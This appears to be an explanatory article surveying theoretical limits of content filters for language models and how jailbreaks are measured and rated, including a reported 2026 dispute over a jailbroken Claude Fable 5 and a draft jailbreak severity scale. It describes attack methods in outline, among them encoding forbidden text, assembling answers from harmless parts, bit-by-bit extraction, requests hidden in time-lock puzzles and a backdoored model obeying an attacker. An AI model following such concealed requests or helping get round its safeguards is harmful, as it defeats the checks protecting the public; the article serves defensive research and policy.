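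They therefore offer a second argument that covers outputs of limited length. A forbidden text is still forbidden after encoding, as long as the reader can decode it. Any harmless-looking output stands for a forbidden one under some code. A filter that can't identify the reader's code must then allow everything or nothing.

Amer and colleagues say that a perfect filter exists at every length. They explain that this is compatible with the impossibility result because their policy is a fixed set of texts, whereas the other policy depends on what the reader can decode. The second argument also assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails if the filter also reads the prompt, where the user has to describe the code. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues reads both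 the prompt and the output, for much the same reason.

### Answers assembled from permitted parts

Reading a whole exchange doesn't help a filter if each exchange is harmless on its own. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, but its separate functions also occur in legitimate software. A user who knows how to combine these functions can ask for each one in a separate conversation and assemble the answers into ransomware. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts.

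Even a filter that allows only two different outputs cannot stop a user from extracting a forbidden text if the model follows instructions well enough. The user can let one output stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for the text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each would take 16,000 queries. Only a filter that allowed a single output would prevent this.

A mosaic attack, however, requires the user to know how to combine the parts. Any text can be assembled from letters, but supplying the alphabet gives the user no information about a text, because they would already need to know the text to put the letters in order. How much the attack gains depends on how much of the difficulty lies in obtaining the parts and how much in combining them, which Glukhov and colleagues say must be assessed case by case.

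Glukhov and colleagues conclude that blocking forbidden content is a security problem rather than a classification problem. The right label for a text depends on facts that are not in it, such as which code the reader knows and what information the reader has already collected, and better training cannot give a classifier those facts. Security engineers face a similar problem with malware. No program can detect it perfectly, so they limit the damage by controlling access and monitoring users. For language models, Glukhov and colleagues suggest separating trusted from untrusted users and sources, and keeping untrusted text away from sensitive tools and data.

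*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an attack in which one model splits a forbidden question into smaller ones, puts them to the target model and combines the replies. The paper's proposed defence limits how much forbidden information the replies may leak, and enforces the limit by randomising them. This gives a guarantee against assembling a forbidden answer from the replies, but makes the replies less useful.

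### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that harm is well defined and ask how much computation it takes to detect. Providers usually want a filter to be much faster than the model because it has to check every message. The paper proves that this difference in speed can be enough to defeat the filter.

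The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. These are quick to make, but solving one takes a fixed number of sequential steps, so extra processors don't help. Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The puzzle looks like random data to anyone without enough time to solve it. Language models use random data to choose their words, so an attacker can hide the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. A filter that rejected such prompts would have to reject innocent ones just as often.

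A filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues reply that a trustworthy filter that powerful could replace the model, and that an untrustworthy one would itself need to be aligned. They conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment.

The theorem proves that every faster filter fails for some model, not for every model. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds, which the 2025 paper acknowledges is contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result by applying it to any filter-based system. Ball and colleagues argue that an external filter must work for every model, regardless of its internals. They also point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves exploited one that had looked theoretical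 to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

Two further versions of the theorem extend the result to filters with far more computing power, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker using a cryptographic key. This condition fits a model with a deliberate back door better than an ordinary jailbreak.

The result for output filters holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. It assumes that detecting the harm takes much more computation than the filter can do, as it might for a complicated business plan whose damage appears later. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) works through the proof formally and shows that it constructs a new standard of harm along with the new model. Ball and colleagues themselves say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.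 The theorem therefore has little bearing on outputs that an expert could identify as dangerous by reading them.

The final version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% in encoded form. This shows that a small filter can miss what a larger model can read. The experiments do not test the theorem, because simple encodings are much easier to undo than time-lock puzzles, and developers could train a filter on them.

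Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a lower limit on harm in practice. They put several kinds of filter around current models and gradually increased the number of queries each filter could make. The measured rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, and if this method wrongly flagged some harmless responses, the measured rate would stay above zero even if no harmful ones remained.

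### Defences that rewrite the prompt

Some defences rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, which might destroy a hidden request. Ball and colleagues connect this to watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as the work of a particular model. They prove that if a watermark of the right type survives a certain kind of rewriting, a hidden request can too. The proof again relies on a model specially constructed to receive the request.

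Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, reach a limit on rewriting without any cryptography. They give each prompt x a harm score f(x) that changes smoothly from prompt to prompt, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. A defence D turns x into D(x). They prove that D cannot have all three of these properties:

- Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Safe prompts stay as they are.
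- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

As a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe, the filter D leaves it unchanged until its score reaches the threshold τ. Because D has no sudden jumps, it also cannot change the prompt whose score first reaches τ. That prompt keeps a score of exactly τ, so it is not safe. The proof checker Lean has verified the whole argument.

The theorem by Bhatt and colleagues thus guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through, and that prompt may be hardly worse than a permitted one. The guarantee extends to clearly unsafe prompts only if the harm score rises steeply enough near the threshold. The theorem also assumes that prompts can vary gradually, but real prompts consist of separate tokens, and the paper's results for that case are weaker. Bhatt and colleagues list what their theorem leaves out, which includes most of the defences in use, such as safety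 training, output filters and classifiers that reject prompts.

### What the theorems leave open

Ball and colleagues exclude filters with access to the model's internals, such as activation probes, which reuse the model's own computation. If a model had to unlock a hidden request before obeying it, the request would have to be present somewhere in its activations, where a probe might detect it. No theorem guarantees detection, since a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. But the original argument from computing power doesn't apply to probes, and the 2026 version calls for access to the model's internals.

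Two of the same researchers have since found a case where extra computation provably helps the defender. In the setting studied by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the defender publishes a model, the attacker studies it and chooses inputs, and the defender then computes further before answering. They construct a task on which such a defender withstands attackers that would beat any fixed model trained with the same resources. The task is artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions, but the result gives some theoretical support to Zaremba and colleagues' finding that models often resist attacks better when they reason for longer.

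All these theorems are also consistent with narrower guarantees, such as certificates that cover only a few added or replaced tokens. Amer and colleagues point to another kind, for models that act through tools. No filter can determine from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor that checks each action before it happens can block every deletion and nothing else. This works when the harm is a specific action. If the harm lies in what a text tells its reader, the monitor has to classify the text before delivering it, which is the same problem the filter faced.

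The theorems also say little about how often a filter fails or how hard an attack is to find. Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the permitted outputs as one likes, although no general method will construct it. Attackers do not follow a fixed pattern, so average accuracy says little about them. For that case, the paper gives a simple bound:

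expected loss per use ≥ a × s × l,

where a is the chance that a user is an attacker, s is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and l is the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in 100,000 is an attack and one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a service with ten million uses a day will suffer a successful attack about every ten days. An improvement that made s ten times smaller would stretch this to a hundred days. None of the theorems rules that out, and the value of s has to come from measurement.

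## Effort and severity in deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that attacks leading companies' systems with their cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. AISI defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Because it has broken every system, AISI compares them by how long its experts need to find such an attack.

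### Why testers count hours

A success rate measures how often existing prompts work. A measure of expert time includes the time spent finding those prompts, which is most of the work against a well-defended system. A long search also gives the provider more chances to detect the attacker through monitoring, though the attacker may give up before being caught.

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert searched each for a universal jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system, because an already public attack worked on it. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI attributes such progress to added layers of protection, including new kinds of safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and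 fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

The ratio is uncertain because it compares only two searches. If two systems were equally hard to break and an expert had a constant chance of success per hour, the second search would by luck take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 43. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The time an attack takes depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The experts also improve with practice, so their times may understate how much the defences have improved. But once someone publishes an attack, nobody else has to repeat the search. Expert hours may also matter less as attackers automate the work. AISI reported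 in February 2026 that this is possible even against strongly defended systems.

### Uneven protection

The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend on the type of misuse. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Companies often build extra safeguards for only a few kinds of request, and AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to protect without turning away honest users. The time also varies by provider, with AISI taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

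More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that the large improvements in robustness came from companies' investment in safeguards.

A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, shows how little protection a model can have without that investment. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three kinds of attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain. The quickest took about 15 minutes of effort because it reused a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor unchanged.

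The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop and did no better. An attacker needs only the easiest attack, so any measured time is an upper limit on the effort required. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

These 15 minutes are not strictly comparable with AISI's seven hours because the two teams used different experts and requests. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a test of plain requests alone.

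### Costs and success rates for later models

In July 2026, FAR.AI began measuring attackers' effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and recombined them. FAR.AI ran the resulting attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak this way. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

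For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's method probably makes the two strongest models look harder to attack than they are. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI used about 1,500 combined attacks, some chosen at random and some with an expert's guidance, and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to each refusal. FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could find many more weaknesses. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

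The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, covers newer models but measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. Gray Swan collects the attacks through public competitions. In November 2026, its figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would include at least one success about 51% of the time for the first model and 95% for the second. Real attempts are not independent, and a single success need not be a universal jailbreak, so these rates cannot be used to estimate how many hours an expert would need to find one.

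### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Effort also means little without a description of what the attacker gets for it. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

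No agreed boundary separates narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it gets answers to at least three-quarters of the requests in one domain, while the reward programme for Anthropic's prototype classifiers required answers to all ten of its questions. An attack that got answers to eight of the ten would meet the first threshold but not the second. A company can therefore truthfully report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak while another tester reports one from the same results.

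### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. According to the company, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The public release of Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards.

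Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the model's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that US officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof of a problem. They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

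The government's case concerned Anthropic's response as well as the bypass. A senior White House official, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls a "last resort" after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, supported the order and called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

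Officials may also have had more than one report to consider. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. There was a reasonable argument for acting before anyone knew how serious the problem was. If the bypass had exposed the model's full abilities, attackers could have used them during the investigation, whereas the government could lift a suspension later.

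In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model over one of them would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

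Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, the less capable models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result, because the order had taken its newest product off the market. It is also the source for the claim that government researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Its June 12 statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which it acknowledged on June 30. The government's side is no easier to check, because its main accounts come from unnamed officials and the public cannot see the National Security Agency's assessment.

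If Anthropic's comparison is right, it is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little new ability. It does not show what the same technique would have made possible on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but testing can support that claim without proving it.

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique and had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. This did not settle the dispute, because although the government had obtained a fix, Anthropic still maintained that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work.

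The use of export controls was contentious. The Commerce Department had often sent exporters letters imposing licence requirements, usually for dealings with particular foreign parties, but Just Security, a legal journal, called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

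### The draft severity scale

During the dispute, there was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and a jailbreak's rating depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
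|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker obtains. The other two axes, discoverability and ease of weaponisation, describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Discoverability concerns the work of obtaining the technique, and ease of weaponisation concerns the work that remains for someone who already has it. A single figure for expert time can mix these two kinds of effort together. The seven-hour attack on AISI's second system would have scored low on discoverability while it stayed secret,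 but the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would get the full score.

The four scores add up to a total that determines the provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. On such a scale, addition is reasonable because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. If each point on any axis stands for the same multiple of risk, then

severity ∝ gain × breadth × ease × discoverability.

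If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. A product is also zero if any factor is zero. The draft applies this rule to capability gain, so a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other properties.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

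The discretion to raise a level matters because adding the scores can rank a less serious jailbreak above a more serious one. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that takes great effort and exposes one disastrous flaw might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. A public trick that helps slightly with many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. Few people would consider the trick more serious if the flaw were in software that hospitals and banks depend on.

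### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the example considers cases in which a jailbroken model finds it at different times.

In December 2021, before any other tool can find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that gets a model to find it gives an attacker something they could not get elsewhere. Capability gain is therefore high, and the assessor goes on to score the other three axes. Today, every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so even the same output would provide zero capability gain, and the scoring would stop at CJS-0.

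The same reasoning supports Anthropic's position in June. If weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was at or near zero. An official using the scale would have had to show that the technique could do more than the report demonstrated. That is a sensible requirement for a recall, but Anthropic also proposed a standard under which its own incident looks mild.

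### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain depends on which tools the assessor counts as widely available. Anthropic includes weaker AI models, so each release of a more capable model lowers the score of jailbreaks in every other model. When this baseline of available tools rises, a jailbreak adds less to what attackers can do. The world is safer if the baseline rose because defenders have better tools, as with Log4Shell, but not if it rose because another company released a dangerous model with poor safeguards.

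It is also unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models that have been jailbroken. In June, Anthropic stressed that other models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. But FAR.AI spent $24 to find a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks, so an attacker could obtain that help almost as easily as help from an unprotected model. If assessors include it in the baseline, one company's weak safeguards make jailbreaks at all the others look less serious, but if they leave it out, they overstate what an attacker gains.

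AISI argues against dismissing a jailbreak just because the ability it exposes will soon be common. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when criminals can easily get an ability, which gives defenders time to prepare. A jailbreak that exposes the ability six months early deprives defenders of six months to prepare, even if the jailbreak would score zero by the end of that period.

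The companies have the most information about their models, but also an interest in low scores. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the industry, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony*). A shared system prevents each company from choosing its own definitions, but these six do not include the developers of Grok or DeepSeek, and the Forum is not independent of the companies whose jailbreaks it would help to rate.

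### Whether narrow jailbreaks add up

The draft scores each jailbreak separately and gives narrow ones a low score for breadth, but an attacker can collect several. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps that a model refuses to help with, and each new jailbreak unlocks one of these at random. An attacker would need about 11 narrow jailbreaks, on average, to unlock all five steps. Together they would unlock as much of the attack as one universal jailbreak, although each might score no higher than CJS-1.

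The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed ones. But they have to know about the others, which different people may have found and kept to themselves. The draft also leaves the size of the increase to the assessors' judgement. A provider that fixes narrow jailbreaks more slowly than people find them could therefore have a growing problem while every individual score stays low.

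The same arithmetic also suggests why fixing narrow jailbreaks is worthwhile. If the provider blocks one of the five jailbreaks in time, the attacker has to find another for that step or complete it without the model.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

The scale works best for software flaws because testers can check the baseline directly, by giving several models the same program and seeing which ones find the flaw. For biological weapons, testing whether two models' instructions work would be dangerous.

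The definition of capability gain also fits biology poorly. A jailbreak gets the highest score if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and a lower score if it helps only novices. But much of the concern about biological weapons is that a model could let novices do what experts can already do. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol when they used a leading model instead of the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A scale for biology would need to give considerable weight to helping novices.

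The Log4Shell rule is also less reassuring for pathogens. When a software flaw becomes public, its maintainers can usually repair it, and scanners can find the systems that still need the repair. Nobody can make a population immune to a pathogen within days, so knowledge about it can remain dangerous long after becoming widely available.

Added ability does not measure the severity of some other harms. A jailbroken model that writes threats to a user's former partner gives the user no new ability, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even though the threats harm the recipient. Anthropic restricts the draft to cybersecurity, and applying it to such cases would require new axes as well as new examples.

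### Criticism since July

The draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says practitioners should watch the proposal closely. However, a software flaw is a specific mistake that a patch can remove, while a jailbreak is often one example of a weakness that attackers can exploit again by rewording the prompt. A provider that blocks the exact prompt may leave the weakness in place, so a low score after a repair may not last.

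FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards rates systems instead of individual jailbreaks. It lists attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand with only the defences that other developers already run. This avoids disputes over what each jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. But a model that passes has resisted only the attacks on the list, and FAR.AI says that passing does not show that a model is secure.

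Other critics are more concerned about what happens after someone reports a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and others, describes an uneven experience even for FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for many developers. Companies listen, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee they will act. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

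Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms one of the most severe kind, but it promises no deadline for the rest. *Anthropic* (December 2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked and that the company was not answering emails. The researcher had described several ways around the company's safeguards in July. This is one side's account and weak evidence of how Anthropic handles reports in general. A severity score could help with such disputes if each level had a deadline and someone other than the developer could assign the score.
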